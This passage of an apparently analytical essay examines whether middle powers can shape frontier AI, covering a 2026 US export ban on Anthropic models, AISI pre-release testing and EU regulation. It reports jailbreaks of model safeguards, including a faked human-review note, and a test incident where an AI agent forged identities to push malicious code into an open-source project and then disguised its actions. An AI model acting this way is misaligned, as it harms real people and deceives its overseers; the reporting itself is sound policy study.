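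Middle powers would have some of that leverage from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier, probably within a couple of years. The treaty would also need to track new chips and control exports of the machines that make them. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could ask for something in return for their help, though the draft allows sanctions and stronger measures against countries that threaten the ban.

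### Companies as the players

In a rival version of the argument, the main players are private companies rather than states. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that middle powers are arriving late at a table where these companies already sit. Newman notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP. This comparison exaggerates the company's power, because market value reflects expected profits over many years, while GDP measures one year's output. A better reason to take the argument seriously is Segal's point that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do and could cut weaker states off in a dispute.

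Companies have a great deal of discretion, but their home governments can still overrule them. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its models.

If companies do make most of the decisions, middle powers may have more influence than the two-state version of the argument implies. A company can weigh a demand against its expected profits, while a government may treat the same demand as a threat to national survival. Middle powers can also deal with companies directly. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) reports that AISI and the EU obtained access or briefings from Anthropic and OpenAI. Access gives outside officials a chance to find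 problems and ask for changes, though it does not show that either company changed a model.

### What joint action could preserve

Brookings argued in a September 2026 paper that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others have enough capital, technology and market size to preserve real agency if they act together. It proposed "modular sovereignty", in which countries share the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs and compute, while each controls how it uses the results. They would concentrate on robotics and industrial AI for settings such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as what it costs.

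Public purchasing would provide the market. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, compared with up to €10 billion in public money for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Brookings suggests beginning with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still be exposed to American export controls.

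Others also see an opportunity for middle powers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours small partnerships built on complementary strengths. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a joint project would give its members more influence over global AI governance if they act before the two-power structure becomes entrenched.

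Brookings mostly promises resilience and choice, not influence over the frontier. The paper even advises against using chip supplies to apply pressure. But independent capacity could give a country influence by making its other threats less harmful to itself if carried out. For example, Norland's threat of a ban could become credible again if its hospitals had an adequate substitute for the American model they rely on, even one well behind the frontier.

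### No influence on pace, or none at all

The premises support the weak conclusion much better than the strong one. Premises 1 and 2 identify the decision-makers in both cases, so the difference comes from the other three. A demand to slow down threatens the developer's lead, gives its home state a strong reason to retaliate and may require a coalition that lasts for years.

Slowing development also poses a coordination problem that adding safeguards often does not. If a middle power slows only American developers, Chinese ones catch up, and vice versa, so each superpower has a reason to refuse unless the other slows down too. A single developer can add a filter or accept an outside test without waiting for its rivals, as long as doing so takes little time.

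Even small demands can provoke a large reaction if Washington objects to foreign regulation in principle. This is the best defence of the strong conclusion, but it would have to hold for every demand, however easy to meet or quietly made. One well-documented safeguard that a frontier developer added because of a middle power would refute the strong conclusion. The weak conclusion would be false only if a middle power caused a developer to train or release a frontier model later than it otherwise would have.

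## Lobbying Washington, and the June 2026 cut-off of foreign users

A middle power that cannot sway a developer directly can try to persuade the US government, whose orders to developers take effect quickly. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, and by that night nobody in the world could use the company's two newest models. An ally that could prompt such a letter might change a safeguard or a release date without passing a law of its own, but the hard part is persuading Washington.

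### What an ally can offer or threaten

Allies have much that Washington values. Britain shares signals intelligence with it, Japan and Germany host American bases, and several allies supply the American chip industry. Allies are also customers, and in July 2025 President Trump created a programme to sell them packages of American AI infrastructure, tools and models. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the June order undercut this programme.

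Most of these assets make poor threats. If Britain held back intelligence to win a concession on AI, it would risk losing American intelligence that it needs more. A government that closed an American base would weaken its own defence. In the earlier inequality, E + R is far larger than B, so Washington can assume the ally is bluffing. Withholding chip-making supplies would hurt the United States more, but most of the pressure over those supplies has come from American officials, who want to limit Dutch and Japanese sales to China.

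Offers are easier to believe. An ally can promise investment, lower taxes on American technology firms or help with testing models. But it usually wants other things from Washington too, such as lower tariffs or support for Ukraine, and it can't use a concession to bargain for those if it has already used it to bargain over AI. Sometimes an ally has to reassure Washington just to avoid trouble. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, British diplomats sought to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

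Past help does little to protect a country's access. AISI spent part of the spring helping to test the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the two models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). British users still lost the model three days after its release. Britain similarly lost access to American nuclear research in 1946, after its scientists had worked on the atomic bomb.

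The route also depends on who governs in Washington and which department makes the decision. The Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The law and policy site Just Security traced this power to a 2018 act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Foreign ministries and armed forces have their closest American contacts at State and Defense, so Commerce did not need formal approval from the officials most likely to speak up for allies.

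Allies can also lobby Congress, but it responds slowly. Four House members from both parties sent the Commerce Department twelve questions on 18 June, none of them about allies (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five Democratic senators asked how the administration would avoid disrupting allied users (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), but they wrote on 3 August, a month after the ban had ended. As members of the minority, they also could not compel an answer.

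### From partner access to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the company gave an early version only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by June. They included power, water and healthcare organisations, and Anthropic said it had partners in "more than 15 countries", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026).

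The EU was about to join them. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The offer was a modest success for direct diplomacy with a developer, but it lasted only days.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards. When the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (quoted by Bloomberg, republished by News Times, 2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence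 users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It disputed the danger, saying that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Export-control experts told Reuters that remote use of a model may not legally count as an export. Anthropic complied anyway because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

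US officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the risk, and had not set out to target Britain or Europe, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found this odd given the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China, and wrote "I have no words" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

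### The requests at the G7 summit

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, which gave allies an unusually good chance to lobby. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies. An American official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, 2026). City AM cited a Telegraph source who said Britain had "zero chance". DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Washington rejected the request.

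The official had a point, because if Fable 5's safeguards were faulty, they were just as faulty for customers in Britain. Exempting Britons would also have required nationality checks, which Anthropic could not perform.

Other governments asked for different things. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, favoured giving "trusted partners", whether countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick at the opening dinner. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also raised the matter with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Bloomberg, 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*). India's prime minister, a guest at the summit, called for "broad and inclusive" access.

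Canada's Mark Carney, by contrast, told reporters that countries would be at fault if they "don't build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

The summit produced no exemption. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Macron predicted progress on access in the coming weeks.

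### Who got the ban lifted

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Diplomats had used the same phrase at Evian, but according to Chatham House every partner was American. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its foreign partners. The allies therefore regained Fable 5 no sooner than other countries.

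Anthropic paid for the reversal with promises to Washington. It agreed to look for and fix security risks, to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave more detail:

- The US government gets expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
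- Anthropic tells it quickly about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.
- Anthropic sets up dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research.
- Anthropic works with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags more harmless coding requests. This is a clear case of a government changing a frontier model's safeguards, but it was the developer's own government. Anthropic made no promises to allies in its announcement.

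None of the published explanations for lifting the restrictions credits allied pressure. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Wingrove and Metz reported that American officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. Fortune (2026) emphasised Anthropic's new willingness to cooperate and its planned share listing, which a hostile government could have spoiled. Other outlets pointed to industry criticism and fears that foreign rivals would catch up, though The Next Web cautioned that this was analysis and not an official account.

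Without the allies' lobbying, the ban would probably have ended at about the same time. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter of protest by the time the summit opened. The best argument that the allies had influence is that Washington feared losing them as customers. The five senators made much the same argument as Macron, adding that the share price of one Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the ban. But a government that fears losing foreign customers may respond to the market even if no foreign leader asks it to.

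### The diffusion rule of January 2025

Allies had fared better a year earlier, in a dispute over chips. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and the Netherlands, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and the Gulf states, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could raise its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export rules.

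The rule put ten EU members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected the day it was announced, arguing that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The lower-tier allies had got what they wanted, and the Commerce Department cited damage to relations with the dozens of countries the rule had downgraded, as well as the burden on American companies. In June 2026 no official gave allies that much credit.

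The chip industry had been asking for the same thing, however, and had better access to the White House. Nvidia attacked the rule before the Biden administration had even published it. A week after the rule came out, Donald Trump took office, keen to undo Biden's AI policies. In February, Microsoft urged the new administration to relax the caps, warning that countries such as Poland and Switzerland would otherwise turn to China for AI. The companies and the change of president would very likely have been enough without any complaint from Brussels or Warsaw. Those complaints probably would not have been enough on their own, since the Biden administration had heard them and kept the rule.

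The Gulf states have a stronger claim than the Europeans to have influenced the announcement. It came on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, which pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates made large chip deals during the trip. The Europeans relied mostly on argument and had little new to offer in return. Even so, the timing doesn't show how much of the influence was the Gulf states' and how much was Nvidia's, because Nvidia wanted to sell them the chips.

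### Could the successes be secret?

Diplomats often say that their best work never becomes public. An ally that talks an administration out of a bad idea has good reason to keep quiet, especially if the president dislikes appearing to give way. Official records would reveal little about such efforts. In November 2026 a British MP asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed with American counterparts Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and proposals to let the US government halt AI development. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records the minister's reply that the UK "engages regularly" with the United States on AI, which is consistent with either a decisive intervention or none.

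But the June episode did not stay secret for long. Reporters saw Lutnick's private letter within days, and diplomats and American officials told them about the talks anonymously. British ministers also had a strong motive to claim some credit when the ban ended. During the ban, two of them had used it to argue for more AI capability at home. PoliticsHome uncovered quiet British diplomacy later that summer, but the diplomats were offering reassurance rather than winning a concession.

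Hidden successes are most likely where an ally stopped a plan early, before anyone outside government had heard of it. Declassified cables or American officials' memoirs might eventually reveal some. Until then, the possibility of such successes is a reason not to rule out allied influence entirely, but it is not evidence of that influence.

### Washington decides, and changes its mind

Both cases support premise 2 of the two-player argument, that developers and their home states make the decisions. In June 2026 the home state was the stronger of the two. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign partners and had customers waiting, but the US government overrode it with a single letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass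 the voluntary review process.

The cases provide less evidence about the other premises. No ally is known to have made a threat in June, so premise 4, on fear of retaliation, went untested, unless fear is why nobody made one. Evian gives some support to premise 5, that outsiders cannot act together, because Britain sought an exemption for itself while France proposed a wider scheme, but they had only a few days to organise.

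Washington reversed its policy on chips in four months and on models in eighteen days, each time after powerful American companies had pushed for the change. An ally is therefore likely to do best when it wants what an American company wants and can give that company a reason to lobby. This helps middle powers that want access, because developers and chip-makers want to sell. It is much less likely to help those that want stricter safeguards or a slower pace, since the companies would more often lobby against them.

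## Testing models before release

Britain tries to influence frontier AI mainly by having AISI test developers' models for free. In return, developers give AISI access that ordinary customers don't get. Leading companies backed this kind of pre-release testing at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but no British law requires it. AISI therefore depends on developers finding its work useful and on the US government letting them cooperate, which the government briefly did not do in September 2026.

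### What developers give AISI

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 its website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Even so, £66 million is about 0.01% of this year's estimated American data-centre investment.

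Anyone can pay to test a released model, but AISI usually gets models before release. Developers also let it switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains. Its staff can then measure what the underlying model can do, not just what the public version will do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

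AISI uses this access for two kinds of test. In a capability test, the filters are off and an AI agent attempts a task such as breaking into a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range. In a safeguard test, the filters stay on and the testers try to get around them. The most serious finding is a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works for almost any forbidden request. The testers report their findings to the developer, whose engineers decide what to fix.

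The developer also decides whether to release the model. AISI is not a regulator. It cannot block a launch and does not certify models as safe.

### Fixes that followed AISI's tests

In 2025 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In September of that year, OpenAI wrote that some had led to engineering fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement and some to further training of its classifiers.

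Anthropic published a similar account in the same month. British and American government testers had bypassed early versions of its classifiers, in one case by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just patching that flaw.

These cases are much stronger evidence of influence than Japan's request over Sora 2, because the developers made specific fixes after specific reports. But both developers have their own testers, who would probably have found some of the flaws eventually. Anthropic did not separate AISI's contribution from that of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whereas OpenAI attributed the dozen or so reports to AISI. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but they also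 had to admit that their safeguards had failed.

This refutes the strong form of the two-player argument, that middle powers cannot change even a safeguard. But the changes required little of the developers and were in their own interest, so they are little evidence of what AISI could achieve if a company disagreed with it.

Safeguards have improved since AISI began testing them, though they still fail. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. AISI deserves only part of the credit for this improvement, because developers were also investing in better classifiers for their own reasons.

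Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described delaying or cancelling a release because of these tests. A developer could delay a release without explaining why, so it may have happened, but the documented effects are on safeguards rather than the pace of releases.

### Warning governments about cyberattacks

AISI's capability tests are mainly useful to governments. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

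The simulated networks in the early tests lacked active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, an enterprise network whose design had passed a security review and which contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it.

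Findings like these could influence development indirectly if they persuaded a developer's home government to act. But the report that prompted the US government to cut off Fable 5 in June came from Amazon, not AISI.

### When a test reached the public internet

In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing attacked real people and organisations. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access, both standard practice in its cyber testing at the time.

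AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

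AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It contained the incident within about an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI admitted that nobody had been watching the test in real time and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its intended scope, but this doesn't fully explain the problem because some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

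The incident gave developers reason to be wary of AISI, which had lost control of their models while the filters were off and had published a report on 4 August that made those models look dangerous. But AISI had also found deceptive behaviour that it had never seen so clearly in the real world, and it disclosed its own mistakes along with the finding.

Anthropic kept working with AISI on the incident, and on 23 October the two published separate investigations. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

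So far, the clearest change has been to AISI's own testing methods. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI (2026) reports extensive work on security, containment and monitoring. The investigation also identified a specific fault for developers to correct, but that doesn't mean they have changed their models.

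### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

On 1 September, four weeks after AISI's report on the incident, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that similar American organisations had received access. The decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

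According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic had not explained the decision or linked it to AISI's findings, though it was natural to suspect that the July incident was the reason.

On 24 September, Politico gave a different explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

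The White House's request is a more likely cause of Anthropic's decision than the July incident. The request also covered OpenAI, whose model had played only a small part in that incident. Stan notes that Anthropic's launch announcement had described Mythos 5.1 as available only to a group of American organisations and promised to work with the US government on expanding access. The timing of the request is less certain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes Anthropic's decision to a White House instruction in September, but Anthropic launched the model on 1 September. Officials may have made the request earlier, or Anthropic may have anticipated it after its experience in June.

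It is unclear how far OpenAI complied, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the same day Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. By the time Politico published its story, it was too late to test any of the three before release.

### How AISI regained access

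The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October report in *The Telegraph* that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. According to Butcher's summary of the same report, the change also applied to Google DeepMind and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

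If Narayan's lobbying was decisive, Britain did better in October than the allies had at the G7 summit in June, though it was also asking for much less. Washington could let a small government institute test models without making them available to every British customer, and American developers would get free help with their safeguards.

Britain may not deserve the credit. British officials had an interest in claiming it, and the White House did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. The administration was also becoming more concerned about safety. Two days before the *Telegraph* story, its AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Even without lobbying, AISI might have received the models once American officials had finished testing them. Britain probably helped to bring the change forward, but it only regained the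 access it had before September.

By December, AISI was working with both companies again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Mythos 5.2's documentation, lists a section of that documentation on AISI's testing. On 1 December, AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra run with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, which suggests that OpenAI still trusted AISI despite the July incident. The summary of those tests does not mention when AISI received the model, so the tests are better evidence of renewed cooperation than of access before release.

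### Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore

Other middle powers have founded similar institutes, but with fewer visible results. Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, when the company opened an office in Tokyo. The memorandum made cooperation easier but did not by itself lead to changes in any model.

The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore have also taken part in joint tests through an international network. In one exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK led on cybersecurity. The fraud and leakage tests covered nine languages, which could expose failures that tests in English would miss, but the main purpose was to improve testing methods, not to judge particular models. Shared methods may help smaller institutes earn the kind of access AISI has, but they are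 not yet evidence of influence over developers.

### Making testing a legal duty

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that a planned law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding. They were still voluntary nearly two years later, when the White House intervened. Narayan was due to argue in October 2026 that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. But his planned amendments, as Butcher describes them, would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, rather than require developers to submit models for testing.

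A legal duty would treat all developers alike, so a company that cooperated would not lose time to a rival that refused. It would also give a developer a reason to turn down an informal request from Washington. The main objection is that developers would withhold their models from Britain or move their operations elsewhere.

The strength of this objection depends on what the law demands. Suppose Britain banned the sale of a new model until AISI had tested it for three weeks. As with Norland's demand for outside testing, a developer with many British customers would probably comply, especially if AISI's tests ran alongside its own. But it could comply by launching in Britain three weeks after everywhere else, and attackers abroad would then have the model before AISI had finished. Preventing this would require a worldwide delay, which Britain is unlikely to secure by threatening to close its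 own market.

The law would have the least effect on a model like Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations, so a ban on selling it in Britain would have cost the company nothing. Because the law applies to sales, it would also not cover models that developers use only internally, which AISI now considers another possible source of harm.

Forcing developers to take part could also make the tests worse. AISI's safeguard work depends on developers explaining how their systems work and sharing internal tools. A law could require them to hand over a model with its filters off, but a reluctant company could still answer questions slowly and provide only what the law specified.

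Britain could make the threat stronger by applying the duty to companies instead of individual models. A developer that sold anything in Britain would have to give AISI each new model at the same time as any other outside tester. Refusing would put all of its British revenue at risk, even if it sold the model only to Americans. But if the White House again asked developers to let American officials test first, the British law would require them to refuse. This would make American retaliation more likely, and if Washington issued a formal order, as it did in June, the developers would probably obey and accept the penalty in Britain.

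## National regulation and threats to leave a market

A government that cannot give a developer orders can still set conditions on sales to its own people and companies. The developer can then comply everywhere, comply only in that country or stop selling there. Other countries benefit only if the developer complies everywhere, which depends mostly on how much the market is worth and how much a separate version would cost.

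### When one market's rules spread

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which a company applies one large market's rules worldwide because making separate products would cost more. This requires a market too valuable to abandon, a regulator able to catch and punish violations, and a product that is costly to make in different versions for different markets. Bradford adds that the regulator must want strict rules and that whatever it regulates must be unable to move abroad.

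The EU's market is valuable enough to deter AI developers from leaving over regulation. It has about 450 million people and roughly a sixth of the world's economic output, and none of the leading American developers has left it. No other middle power has a market nearly as large.

The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is less certain. The European Commission can demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). But its AI Office had only 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare,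 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Researchers disagree about whether it is costly for AI developers to follow one market's rules only in that market. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that handle personal data, and then had no reason to keep laxer ones elsewhere. On this argument, AI is different because the main expense is building the model, and a developer can sell the same model everywhere, with full documentation in Europe and very little elsewhere. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much.

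Whether one country's rule has effects in other countries depends on what it requires. A developer can easily add a filter, a warning or an age check in one country alone. But a rule that makes it protect its weights better from theft helps everyone, because there is only one set to protect. A rule about what goes into training would also affect other countries, unless the developer was willing to train a second model.

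A developer can also withhold a product from a market until it is ready to comply with its rules. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months later than in most other countries. Anthropic brought its Claude app to the EU in May 2024, ten months later than to Britain and the United States.

### What Canada could demand of OpenAI

Rough figures for Canada show how much a mid-sized market could demand. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Canada produces about 2% of the world's economic output, but it is rich and OpenAI does not sell in China, so this estimate assumes that Canada provides 3% of the revenue, or $600 million a year. If serving those customers costs half that amount, a one-year ban would cost OpenAI $300 million, which is L in the earlier inequality.

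Suppose Canada demands outside testing of each new model. AISI's whole budget, about $90 million a year, is a generous estimate of the cost of complying. With $300 million to lose from a ban, OpenAI would do better to comply if it saw more than a 30% chance of one (90 divided by 300).

A three-month delay to a worldwide release would cost far more. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by about $14 billion in 2025, or $3.5 billion a quarter. If the delay held back a quarter of that $3.5 billion for a year, OpenAI would lose nearly $900 million in revenue, or about $440 million after costs. It would then lose less by accepting a one-year ban, even if the ban were certain.

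A ban would also hurt Canadians. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated from a survey that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American consumers in 2024. Adjusted for population, that would be about $11 billion in Canada. Most Canadians could switch to Claude or Gemini, but if they lost even a tenth of the benefit, the ban would cost them $1.1 billion, almost four times OpenAI's loss. Businesses would also have switching costs. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects the harm from inferior AI to grow as small differences between models decide which firms win customers and which cyberattacks succeed. He recommends software that lets users change models easily, which would also reduce the harm from a ban.

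American retaliation could cost Canada even more. The United States imports over $400 billion of Canadian goods a year, so each extra percentage point of tariff would raise about $4 billion, though American importers would pay part of it. Canada would carry out the ban only if backing down would hurt it more than the combined losses from the ban and the retaliation, and OpenAI could reasonably doubt that it would.

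The threat of a fine is more credible because the product would stay on sale. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue would be $600 million, twice its yearly profit from Canadian customers on these assumptions. But OpenAI could leave instead of paying, so Canada could never collect more than OpenAI expects to earn by staying. That amount could still be large, because OpenAI is growing fast and would give up future sales by leaving.

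### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The Garante wanted OpenAI to explain how it used personal data, establish a legal basis for training on it, let people object, and keep out young children. OpenAI restored access on 28 April.

Some of the changes were local, such as an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Users worldwide got a setting to keep their chats out of training, but OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, told Reuters that this came from months of earlier work and not from the ban. The changes affected the product and some of the data available for later training, but OpenAI did not have to retrain its existing models.

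The Italian market was too small to explain why OpenAI complied. When the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, the company said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which would put that revenue below €1 million. OpenAI had more reason to fear that the rest of Europe would follow Italy, and European regulators did set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the block.

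In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI. OpenAI had established a European base in Dublin in early 2024, so Ireland's regulator now leads most EU privacy cases against it. The Garante could still act quickly against a developer with no European base, as it did when it blocked China's DeepSeek in January 2025.

### When companies threaten to leave

Developers can also put pressure on governments by threatening to leave a market. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" there if it could not. He objected that a draft might class its models as high-risk. Two days later, after European politicians criticised the threat, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

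The final Act put general-purpose models in a separate category with different duties. But OpenAI had been lobbying for gentler treatment since 2022, and France, Germany and Italy later opposed strict rules, partly to protect European developers, so the threat itself may have achieved nothing. The threat did not change OpenAI's products in Europe or anywhere else.

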